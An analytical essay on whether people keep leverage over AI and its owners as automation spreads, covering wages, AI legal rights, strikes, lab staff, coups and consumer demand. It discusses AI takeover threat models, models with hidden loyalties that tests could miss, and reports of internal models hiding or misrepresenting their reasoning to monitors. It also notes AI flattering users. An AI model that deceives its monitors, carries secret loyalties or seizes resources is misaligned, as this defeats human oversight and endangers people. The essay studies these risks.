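Restrepo's result depends on AI learning to do every bottleneck job. If AI can't do one of them, the people who do it could become more valuable than ever. Suppose AI and robots can do everything in building a house except the wiring. The number of electricians would then limit how many houses get built, however good the machines get at the rest, and electricians could charge most of what a house is worth.

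In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) draw a parallel with the twentieth century, when farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of GDP as they became more efficient, leaving a larger share to less efficient sectors. They also suggest that humans might keep some jobs, for example because training data for them may be hard to collect or because robots may turn out to be clumsier than human hands.

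In Restrepo's model, if progress in AI methods sets the pace of automation, people in the last such jobs earn a scarcity premium, then lose it abruptly when AI learns their last task. If a shortage of compute sets the pace, wages adjust gradually and total pay rises throughout. In the first case, the electricians would have a lot of leverage but might have little warning before they lost it.

Amodei expects most gaps in AI's abilities to close quickly, because AI companies look for weaknesses in each model and train the next one to fix them. Image generators used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people assumed the flaw was permanent. He accepts that physical jobs may protect workers for a while, but points out that machines already do much of the work in factories and that AI can speed up the design of robots. Salib and Goldstein's own examples of robots struggling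 to fold laundry date from 2022 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of what robots can do now.

Another hope is that people will keep wanting other people to serve them. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, gives the "relational sector" as its first candidate for what will stay scarce. This is roughly work where human contact is part of what the customer pays for. Korinek and Juelfs call such jobs *nostalgic* and say that they can support wages only if customers can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine does better work, and can afford the service.

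Restrepo doubts the second condition. He asks whether you would keep a sick child from an AI system that had vast resources to diagnose and treat the illness, just because it lacked the human touch. Amodei is less sure, but notes that many people already find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist.

Demand for human service would support workers' wages more than it would give them leverage. Most customers of a human therapist or waiter would be other people, so therapists who stopped work would hurt their patients but not AI companies. Workers would have more leverage if they provided a service that the owners of AI want badly and can get from only a few people.

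Scarce compute could also keep people employed. Salib and Goldstein take this argument from the economist Noah Smith, who thinks AI may be so valuable in its best uses that nobody will want to use it for ordinary work. In the 50-cent example, the compute for an hour of filing might instead cost $50, because a drug company would pay that much for it. Wages could then be high even though AI did everything better. But a high price for compute also encourages building more of it, and the wage ceiling falls as the supply grows.

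By 2026, AI had advanced much further in ability than in replacing workers. Amodei wrote in January that AI had gone in two years from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers at Anthropic. Around the same time, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) described AI systems finishing software tasks that take experts nearly five hours. That figure comes from METR, an evaluation organization that estimates the length, in a skilled person's time, of the longest tasks AI can complete at least half the time, and has found that this length is growing fast.

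These are mostly software tasks, so they are weak evidence about nursing or plumbing. Amodei thought in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, though he predicted that it could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. People are necessary today, but the tasks that AI can finish are getting longer too quickly for anyone to assume that office workers will still be necessary in ten years.

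### Keeping the peace with AI through trade

Salib and Goldstein want to use trade to prevent a war between people and AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. Current law treats such a system as property, so its owner can switch it off or retrain it, which gives the system reason to resist. They model this conflict as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Both therefore attack, and each gets 1,000.

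Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People could then give an AI computing power in exchange for, say, a cure for cancer, and a court would enforce the deal. Each trade is worth only 3 points to each side, but the two sides can keep trading, whereas a successful attack leaves nobody to trade with. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than it could have gained by attacking.

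This works only if both sides expect to go on trading for a long time. Salib and Goldstein leave out *discounting*, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 points only when d is below 0.0006. With one trade a day, that limit is a discount of about 20 percent a year. An AI that discounted the future more steeply, or that saw more than a one-in-five chance each year of trade breaking down, would do better to attack. If each trade brought 0.3 points instead of 3, the limit would fall to about 2 percent a year.

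So the argument depends on how much people have to offer. Salib and Goldstein note that people could sell AI their land or raw materials only once, and that the incentive for peace would then disappear unless AI still found human labor valuable. By their own account, their argument fails the necessity test. One of them answered a reader of the forum post *AI rights for human safety* who asked whether AI systems with property rights would end up owning everything, saying it would depend partly on whether people kept an absolute or comparative advantage at something.

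They think people could keep a comparative advantage for a very long time. Their example is an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at everything, including looking after its own servers. It can copy itself, so it is never short of time, but it may be short of chips. If so, it gains by hiring people to look after the servers and using every chip to search for primes. If it were short of energy instead, it would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark," because people need energy too.

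Salib and Goldstein reply that a very powerful AI might invent fusion reactors, which would make chips the scarce resource again. But such an AI could presumably also build more chip factories. They also argue that trade becomes more valuable as AI improves. That is true if the AI gets better at finding primes but stays slow at repairs. If it improves at both, as in the example with the programs, each repair saves it the same five programs while its total output grows a thousandfold, so the trade matters less and less to it.

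Salib made further concessions in an interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). He agreed that explaining jobs to people might cost too much, and that if too many people competed for the remaining jobs, labor could get "bid down to almost zero and everybody dies." He also said that if both sides could foresee a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would have reason to fight now. A convincing forecast of human obsolescence could therefore undermine the proposal years before the forecast came true.

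Part of the argument doesn't depend on human labor, because war destroys resources even when the opponent has nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources, in which each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that also divides the 20 percent the war would destroy. But the terms get worse for people as AI gets stronger. If AI had a 99 percent chance of winning the same war, people could expect only 0.8 percent from fighting, and might have to settle for little more.

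Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could win a war with almost no losses. They expect rights to help with moderately powerful systems, which people can't reliably control but could still defeat. Because such a system might use its earnings to become unbeatable, they would withhold any right to self-improvement, copying or full privacy, and would make an AI's other rights depend on its not building up the means to harm people. The proposal could give people more time if the first dangerous systems are moderately powerful and short of chips. It would stop working once people could no longer enforce those conditions, or once human labor saved AI too little to matter.

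In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues propose a different arrangement, in which AI systems would run corporations that identifiable humans must own. The purpose is to establish which AI did what and who is responsible. But the arrangement would also give people a stake in the AI economy that didn't depend on their work, as long as the law protected their ownership.

### Peace without useful people

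Matthew Barnett also supports legal freedoms for AI systems, such as the right to own property and make contracts. He argues that AI systems with no lawful way to pursue their goals have strong reason to hide them, and that being able to earn and spend money openly would give them something to lose by breaking the law. For now, attacking people would be dangerous for AI systems because people control the physical world.

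Barnett's argument, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, doesn't depend on human labor staying valuable in the long run. He expects it to lose its value, and suggests that AI would then have little reason to harm people because they would no longer be in its way, just as hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) likewise expect full automation to make wages collapse, but they think most people will become much better off through income from other sources, such as investments.

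The argument doesn't assume that people stay economically necessary, but what it relies on instead looks weak. Hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to farmers and states that often had no quarrel with them but wanted the land. The people whom Barnett and colleagues describe would be in the way because they would be rich, with claims on a great deal of land, energy and computing power that AI systems could use for something else.

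Giving AIs freedoms also doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. An AI that does better by owning property might do better still by also breaking other laws, if it doesn't get caught. Barnett answers that good institutions can make honest dealing the better option for the great majority of systems. Institutions do this for companies today, but people run the courts and the police. The argument could hold for as long as someone with an interest in protecting people was strong enough to enforce the rules, and how long that lasts doesn't depend directly on human productivity.

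### People as AI's maintenance crew

A simpler reason for confidence is that people maintain the machines AI runs on. AI needs power plants to run and chip factories to replace worn-out hardware. An AI that got rid of people would soon stop running, so a system that planned ahead would leave them alone. Amodei calls AI's lack of a body the best possible counterargument to the fear that it could take over the world.

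This argument depends on a stronger condition than Salib and Goldstein's does. People must be able to do something that AI and its robots cannot do at any price, rather than just be cheaper than compute. At present people can do such things, which is a good reason to think that no AI system could survive killing everyone this year.

AI's need for people to do physical work is a weak reason to think that people would stay in charge. Amodei argues that AI could take over existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of new ones. He adds that it might not need a body, since people often act on behalf of others they have never met. Technicians could keep a power plant running for a company without knowing or caring that an AI made all its decisions. AI would also need only some people, and the rest would have no essential work to withhold. Even the technicians could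 be essential as a group but easy to replace one at a time, like the worker in Korinek and Juelfs's example who switches on the machines each morning.

How long the protection lasts depends on which part of the system would fail first. An AI that turned on people wouldn't need robots for every job on the first day, as long as its equipment kept working until it had them. If its chips last five years and it needs three years to build robots that can make new chips, its dependence on chip factories protects nobody. But a power grid without operators might fail within days, so robots that could run it would have to be ready beforehand. On this argument, people are therefore safest until machines can run the power supply, which could happen well before they can run a chip factory. Power companies have commercial reasons to automate that work, so this protection could disappear without any AI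 system having planned it.

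## Arguments that rely on workers, lab staff and soldiers refusing

The technicians who keep power grids running could do AI enormous harm by walking out together, at least until machines can do their work. Several arguments for expecting AI to stay under control rely on similar refusals by other groups. In these arguments, unions limit how companies use AI, engineers at AI companies restrain reckless employers, and soldiers disobey anyone who tries to seize power with AI's help. Each argument depends on people withholding their labor, so each fails the necessity test. But the arguments would stop holding at different times, and lab employees also have an option that doesn't depend on being hard to replace.

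### Strikes over robots

The argument for relying on unions is that, because companies still need workers, those who object to how a company uses AI can strike until it accepts limits. A contract can then hold the company to those limits even after it no longer needs the workers.

In 2026, workers at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, threatened to strike over its plans for humanoid robots. Hyundai owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics and plans to use its Atlas robots at a plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028, then in other factories. The union wanted explicit assurances that new technology would not eliminate jobs or worsen working conditions (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*), and it also sought a veto over the robots (Stan, 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*). More than 86 percent of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted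 to strike.

Between July and late August, each of Hyundai's two daily shifts stopped work for a total of 60 hours, including the union's first full-day strike in ten years. Industry sources put the losses at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, gives a lower estimate of more than 1 trillion won, which is still large enough to show that Hyundai needed these workers.

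The strikers won higher pay but very little on AI. Monthly base pay rose by 100,000 won (about $72). The union had asked for 149,600 won and Hyundai had offered 80,000, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026). Workers also got a bonus of four months' base pay plus 12.7 million won. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), citing the text of the deal, reported that on job security and AI the two sides agreed only to discuss employment when Hyundai rolls out new businesses. Hyundai also promised to share information about new projects and to hire 500 technical workers by the end of 2028. The company has cut nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade. About 62 percent of those who voted approved the deal.

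Hyundai probably resisted the AI demands because they would have cost it far more than a raise. If robots could save the company 500 billion won a year in South Korea, a promise not to use them for 20 years would cost it 10 trillion won, more than four times the highest estimate of the sales it lost to the strikes. Such a promise costs more as robots improve, which gives the company more reason to refuse. A union's leverage over AI can therefore shrink before any robot is ready to replace its members.

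The union might have been able to win more. The World Socialist Web Site, which is openly hostile to the union's leaders, accuses them of keeping the walkouts short to spare the company. The union also bargains every year, so it will get another chance before the robots start work in Georgia. After that, the robots there might make up some of the production lost to a Korean strike.

Seven booksellers in Washington, D.C., won a strong AI clause. Their three-year contract with Solid State Books allows AI to help them but not to replace or displace human labor, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. They can hardly have had more leverage than 40,000 autoworkers, so the shop probably agreed because it had no plans to hand their work to machines and therefore gave up little. This suggests that workers should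 ask for limits on AI early, before their employer expects to profit from breaking them. A court could enforce the clause even if AI became almost free, but only until the contract expires. The booksellers would then have to renegotiate it with whatever leverage they had left.

Paolo Natali argues in *Who Should Own the Robots?* (The New Republic, July 2026) that some office workers may lose their jobs before they organize. He writes that software engineers have rarely unionized, and that people in such jobs tend to see themselves as labor only after AI has displaced them. His evidence is mostly anecdotes, such as one about an engineer who proudly described becoming "more like an AI manager." Supervising AI agents might give the engineer more leverage than before, but he would have to notice it and find allies before the company could manage without him.

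The argument for relying on unions fails once a company can get strikers' work done for less than it would cost to meet their demands. This could happen in software years before it happens in car factories.

### When engineers object to their own company's AI

AI companies depend on a few thousand highly skilled people, and many of them worry about what they are building. If executives planned something reckless, the argument goes, these people could protest or quit, and the company would have to give in because it couldn't build the next model without them.

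In 2018, Google's employees seemed to prove that workers can stop an AI project by refusing to support it. After learning that the company was helping the US Defense Department analyze drone footage with AI through Project Maven, about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract lapse in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

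The signers made up less than 5 percent of the workforce, and Google could easily have replaced a dozen engineers. But giving in cost the company little, since the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, while Google's parent company took in more than $100 billion a year.

Project Maven continued with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In 2026 the Defense Department replaced Anthropic, which had refused it on safety grounds. The department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Employees can therefore win against their employer without stopping the work, if the customer can take it to another company.

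OpenAI's staff had much more leverage in November 2023. The nonprofit board that controlled the company had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

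Employees rarely have as much leverage as OpenAI's did. Nearly all of them had signed the letter, they could have moved to another employer together, and OpenAI would have needed months or years to rebuild its staff. But they used this leverage to defeat the board, which was meant to restrain the company. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares, which the company's collapse would have ruined. The letter shows that staff can use their leverage to remove a check on an AI company as well as to provide one. It doesn't show that they would side with an executive against a clear safety warning, because the dispute wasn't plainly about safety.

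In 2026 many employees were worried about safety itself. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him but did not resign, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

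By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

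OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Staff pressure may have contributed to these decisions, but Mills doesn't report that anyone threatened to walk out.

Fear of competitors helps explain why. A researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and worry about "less responsible" rivals. Employees who believe this may think that quitting would only help a worse company or open their job to someone less careful. The most worried employees may also resign one at a time, as Coxon did. Each resignation reduces the staff's leverage and leaves colleagues who are, on average, less willing to refuse.

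### How much AI labs still need their staff

In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. If all the staff had walked out, only about 12 percent of changes could have gone ahead as usual.

This figure is much weaker evidence of what would happen if only some people left. Suppose a lab has 1,000 engineers who each steer ten changes a week. If better AI lets each of them steer 100, then 900 could leave and the lab would still work at its old pace, even if 88 percent of changes still needed a human. But it would fall behind any rival that used all its engineers to go ten times faster, so the 900 would keep some leverage as long as the lab had close rivals.

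Labs can also use models that other employers can't buy. In August 2026, Anthropic was using its unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A lab could use such models to do the work of programmers who refuse. Researchers who decide which ideas are worth trying are probably harder to replace.

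Companies with bad reputations have trouble hiring, even if nobody on their staff protests. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this check too, because harmful industries could easily use competent AI instead of human workers.

The argument about lab staff fails once AI can do AI research without them, because the people who understand the danger best could no longer stop the work by leaving. That is also when their refusal would matter most, because a system that can replace the best AI researchers could help build still more powerful systems.

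### Telling outsiders what a lab is doing

An employee who can't stop a project may still be able to tell regulators, journalists or the public about it. Whistleblowing doesn't require being hard to replace. A junior engineer can hand over a document even if the company could fill her job the next day.

Reporting a dangerous plan also takes far fewer people than a strike. Suppose each person who knows about the plan has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. If 1,000 people know, someone will almost certainly report it. The chance that someone does falls to 63 percent if 100 people know, and to 18 percent if 20 know.

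Automation can still weaken whistleblowing, because a lab that uses AI for most of its research needs to tell fewer people what it is doing. Labs also have good security reasons to restrict access to their most powerful models. Even the people with access may not understand what they see. Mills reports that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

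Whistleblowers need legal protection too. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists revealed it. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has protected employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks. It mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who came across a problem by chance might not qualify.

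Even a protected warning achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported in February 2026 that the alarm among AI insiders "hardly registers in the White House and Congress." Coxon and Hubinger got much more public attention that September, but employees were still telling Mills about similar fears two months later. Like lawsuits, whistleblowing depends on people having influence over the state. If they lost it, the public would have no way to respond to what an employee revealed.

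### Soldiers and officials who disobey

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep the government running. If enough of these people refuse, and nobody can replace them quickly, the attempt fails. On this argument, a politician or AI company with very powerful software still couldn't take over a country, because too few people would cooperate.

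Refusals have stopped coups. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed after three days. In Germany in March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The army wouldn't fire on the troops, but millions of workers went on strike, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused him money. Kapp gave up after about four days.

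Refusal fails when someone else will do the job. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. The government removed him, and his army took part in the massacre that June under other commanders.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. Chenoweth and Stephan think peaceful movements encourage this because soldiers have less reason to fear them and because their crowds are larger and more varied, and may include soldiers' friends and relatives.

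Some of the correlation between defections and successful campaigns may exist because soldiers have good reason to desert a government that is about to fall. Refusal has also become a less reliable protection. Chenoweth found in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. This decline came long before anyone had robot soldiers, either because governments were getting better at surviving mass protest or because movements were becoming less effective.

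Soldiers also carry out coups. *Global Instances of Coups* (Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. So the need for soldiers protects people only where enough soldiers object to the person trying to take power.

### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers' need for soldiers may have helped ordinary people get the vote. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why democracies arose and argues that rulers could raise large armies more easily if they offered political rights. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws were passed around the time of major wars. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, including some soldiers as young as 19.

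This differs from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Von Knebel doubts that this fear was the main cause, partly because countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. But private gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat Acemoglu and Robinson describe, which comes from organized crowds and armies whose loyalty is uncertain. The timing of suffrage laws doesn't show which explanation is right either, because wars also cause revolutions. Germany, for example, became a democracy after it had lost a war that required millions of conscripts and after sailors and workers had overthrown its emperor.

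The two theories imply different dangers from AI. If elites shared power only because they feared revolution, the danger comes from machines that can put down revolts, as Garfinkel argued. If elites also needed people to fight foreign enemies, robots that fought only abroad would remove a reason to share power, even if no elite feared its own citizens.

Technology has already changed how many soldiers great powers want. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 for *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). They found that railroads made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, because trains could move and supply far more men. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful. Von Knebel cites this paper for the link between armies and political rights, but its data cover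 army size, so the link to voting needs other evidence.

The decline of mass armies partly tests what happens when people lose their military value. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after years of complaints that men old enough to be drafted couldn't vote. It stopped drafting people two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Several European countries also gave up conscription without shrinking the electorate. So political rights can outlast the need that helped create them. But these states still depended on their citizens' work and taxes, and their smaller armies were still made up of people who could disobey. Intelligence abundance could remove both constraints at once.

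### Coups that need very few people

Tom Davidson doubts that AI would gradually disempower everybody, and is much more worried that it could help a few people seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and that AI could replace all of them. They think this could make coups possible even in established democracies, where plotters have rarely found enough people to help them.

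The simplest route would be to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. A head of state could order the armed forces to adopt robots, supposedly for national defense, and arrange for the robots to follow even illegal presidential orders.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A developer could train a model to serve an army or ministry faithfully until it had a chance to help a particular person take power. Plotters have to recruit people one by one, and any of those people may talk. An AI company might instead build the same hidden loyalty into every copy of a model, and ordinary tests could miss it.

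Exclusive access to very capable AI would also help a small group plan a coup, hack opponents' systems or design new weapons, because it could give the group as much expert labor as a large state agency. If nobody else had comparable AI, the group's opponents might not realize in time what was happening.

A coup could succeed without full intelligence abundance. Suppose it takes 20,000 soldiers to hold a capital city and a plotter can trust only 2,000. The plot would fail today, but if machines could do 90 percent of the soldiers' work, those 2,000 would be enough. The country's economy might still need millions of workers, but to resist, they would have to organize a strike against a government that already controlled the capital.

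The mechanics who maintain the drones could still refuse to work, but a strike won't stop a three-day coup if the drones can operate for a week without maintenance. After the coup, the new ruler could threaten or replace the mechanics.

Military caution is a better reason for doubt. Commanders have good reason not to give control of weapons to systems they can't inspect, and they can insist that humans approve important actions. But human approval works as a check only if the machines can't operate without it. States that fear falling behind rivals may also adopt new systems before they know how to test them for hidden loyalties.

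Replacing soldiers with machines could make some coups harder. If the machines obeyed only lawful commands, generals could not order them against an elected government. Replacing soldiers would also help dictators, and von Knebel lists a lower risk of coups among the ways AI could entrench them. Whether automation protects a government or its citizens depends on whose orders the machines follow.

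Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want AI developers to check models for secret loyalties and to share the most powerful capabilities with several independent institutions. A plotter would then have to win over or defeat each institution. These safeguards would have to be in place before machines replaced many soldiers and officials. In 1920 Kapp couldn't get money because the people who ran the central bank refused to give it to him. If software had run the bank, he would have needed only someone who could change its instructions.

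## Arguments that rely on customers and investors

AI companies need customers to buy their products and, in many cases, investors to cover their losses. Two common arguments rely on customers. The first is that companies will make AI safe because customers won't buy AI that deceives or harms them. The second is that companies won't let people become poor because then nobody could buy their products.

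### Will customers insist on safe AI?

Anthropic has built much of its reputation on the idea that safety attracts customers. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said at a WIRED event, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'" (Briefly, *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*). Her brother Dario has said that safety remains the company's main focus, and Fortune (2026) reports that this stance has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. If the Amodeis are right, careless companies will lose business to careful ones without government intervention.

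Customers can push a company to make its AI safer only if they can tell safe AI from unsafe AI and are the ones harmed when it is unsafe. They also need a safer product that is nearly as good and as cheap, and the company must need their money.

Customers can judge some kinds of safety well. A law firm will soon notice if its AI invents court cases. But the firm can't tell whether the AI has a secret loyalty or behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, since even the developers struggle to find these problems.

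Customers may also like a product that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered its users, and customer complaints led the company to withdraw it within days. But when OpenAI retired the underlying model that August, so many people missed its warmth that the company brought it back for paying users. Some customers also object to safety limits. The US Defense Department dropped Anthropic after a dispute in which the company had refused its requests on safety grounds.

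Harm to other people is a bigger problem. Suppose a chemical company wants AI to run a plant. The cheaper model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, in which the company would lose $10 million and its neighbors $990 million. A safer model removes the risk but costs $200,000 more a year. The safer model would prevent $10 million of expected damage a year, but only $100,000 of that would fall on the company, so it buys the cheaper one.

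Buyers also care about price and what the models can do. OpenAI recovered in the third quarter of 2026 with new models, aggressive price cuts and AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million that quarter. Dario Amodei once worried that market incentives could undermine safety, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

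All these flaws exist today, and governments could reduce them. Independent testing would help customers compare models, and courts could make the chemical company pay for its neighbors' losses. Neither remedy would give customers leverage over a company that no longer needed their money.

Suppose ten million subscribers each pay an AI company $20 a month, and all of them cancel over a safety scandal. The company loses $2.4 billion a year, so it has good reason to spend $500 million to fix the problem. If the subscribers could afford only $1 a month, their boycott would cost the company $120 million a year. Even if they were just as angry, ignoring them for four years would cost less than fixing the problem.

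Kulveit and colleagues expect boycotts to weaken as people's resources shrink relative to everyone else's. This could happen even if the subscribers kept their $20. If the company came to earn a hundred times as much from other buyers, accepting a rule that slowed all its products might cost it a hundred times as much, but the boycott would cost it no more than before.

### Would companies let their customers become poor?

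Walter Reuther, who led the American autoworkers' union, liked to tell a story about visiting an automated Ford plant in the 1950s. A manager asked how he would collect union dues from the machines, and Reuther asked how Ford would get them to buy cars. Many people conclude from this that companies can't afford to replace everyone, because workers are also customers.

The trouble is that no single company employs more than a small part of its own customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry in which every company can see that layoffs will reduce sales. When a company replaces a worker, it saves the wage w minus the cost of the AI, c. The industry loses

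ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in sales, where η is the share of the lost wage that the worker recovers through a new job or benefits, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. With N equal companies, each loses only ℓ/N. A company therefore starts automating when

w − c > ℓ/N.

Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and AI can do the job for $30. After losing the job, the worker gets $20 a day in benefits and spends $80 a day less on the industry's products. If only one of the industry's ten companies automates, it saves $70 and loses $8 in sales, a net gain of $62. But if all ten automate, each saves $70 and loses $80, so each ends up $10 worse off. No company could have avoided a loss by keeping its own worker.

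A monopoly would lose the whole $80 and keep the worker. Competition makes the problem worse, because it spreads the lost sales over more companies. The companies could agree to limit automation, but each would gain by cheating, and outsiders can't easily see how much of its work a company has automated.

Giving customers money doesn't pay either. If one of the ten companies handed out $100 of its profits to workers, it would get back at most $10 in sales. So the argument is wrong about what individual companies will do, even while they need human customers. A government could force all the companies to act together, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation. But then people would be relying on the government rather than on companies' need for buyers.

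The basic version of this model assumes that company owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem shrinks when some of those profits return as spending. Whether the whole economy would run short of buyers depends on what owners do with the money they no longer pay in wages.

### How an economy could run without wages

In a hypothetical economy that produces $100 billion of goods a year, workers earn $60 billion and the owners of capital earn $40 billion. The government taxes each group $10 billion and spends the money. Workers spend the $50 billion they have left, while owners spend $10 billion on themselves and invest $20 billion.

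Now AI takes over all the work. Total output stays the same, but wages fall to zero, so owners receive the whole $100 billion. They pay $20 billion in tax, spend $30 billion on themselves and invest $50 billion.

| Who buys the output | With wages | Without wages |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | $50 billion | $0 |
| Owners, for themselves | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Government | $20 billion | $20 billion |
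| Companies, for investment | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | $100 billion |

Companies still sell everything they make, because someone else now receives and spends the money that once went to workers. But they make different things, so supermarkets close while builders of data centers, power plants and yachts expand. The investment row covers only lasting equipment that companies buy from one another. It leaves out purchases such as a bakery's flour, because the price of the bread already includes the flour.

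If the government gave its whole $20 billion to the former workers, they could buy 40 percent of what they used to. Nothing in the table requires this, and total sales would be the same if the government spent the money on weapons instead.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe an economy that runs largely without wages. They expect companies to rely on ordinary consumers for a short time, until businesses such as café chains fail for lack of customers. Owners of land, energy, robots and computing power would keep trading with one another. States would buy what helps them control territory, and the very rich might want to colonize Mars or just enjoy themselves.

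In Kulveit and colleagues' version, AI systems do more and more of the buying too. Most economic activity might go into building computers for calculations that no human understands or needs, and GDP could grow quickly throughout. In the worst case, the economy would also stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on.

Companies won't keep building factories unless someone will eventually use what they make, but that user doesn't have to be an ordinary consumer. An army, or a billionaire who wants a city on Mars, can keep many factories busy.

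A better reason for doubt, from Bayraktar's *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), is that people can lose their wages without losing their income. In the paper's model, companies automate, and households earn money from both work and shares. Companies sell all their output in every scenario. Households consume less when automation hits low-skilled workers hard and few people own the gains, but more when productivity rises faster and ownership is broader. Based on US data, Bayraktar places the US near the boundary between these two outcomes.

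In the example above, if the former workers owned half the capital, they would have $40 billion a year after tax and could keep most of the supermarkets open. So Drago and Laine's prediction depends on who owns the machines as well as what happens to wages. But the former workers' spending would protect them only as long as something protected their ownership.

Demand can still collapse, most simply when people save money that nobody invests. Suppose the owners in the example save $50 billion, but companies invest only $20 billion because they see their old customers disappearing. Total purchases fall to $70 billion, and $30 billion of goods go unsold. Companies then cut production, which reduces the owners' income. Lower interest rates or prices might encourage enough spending to stop the slump, or the government could borrow the idle savings and spend them.

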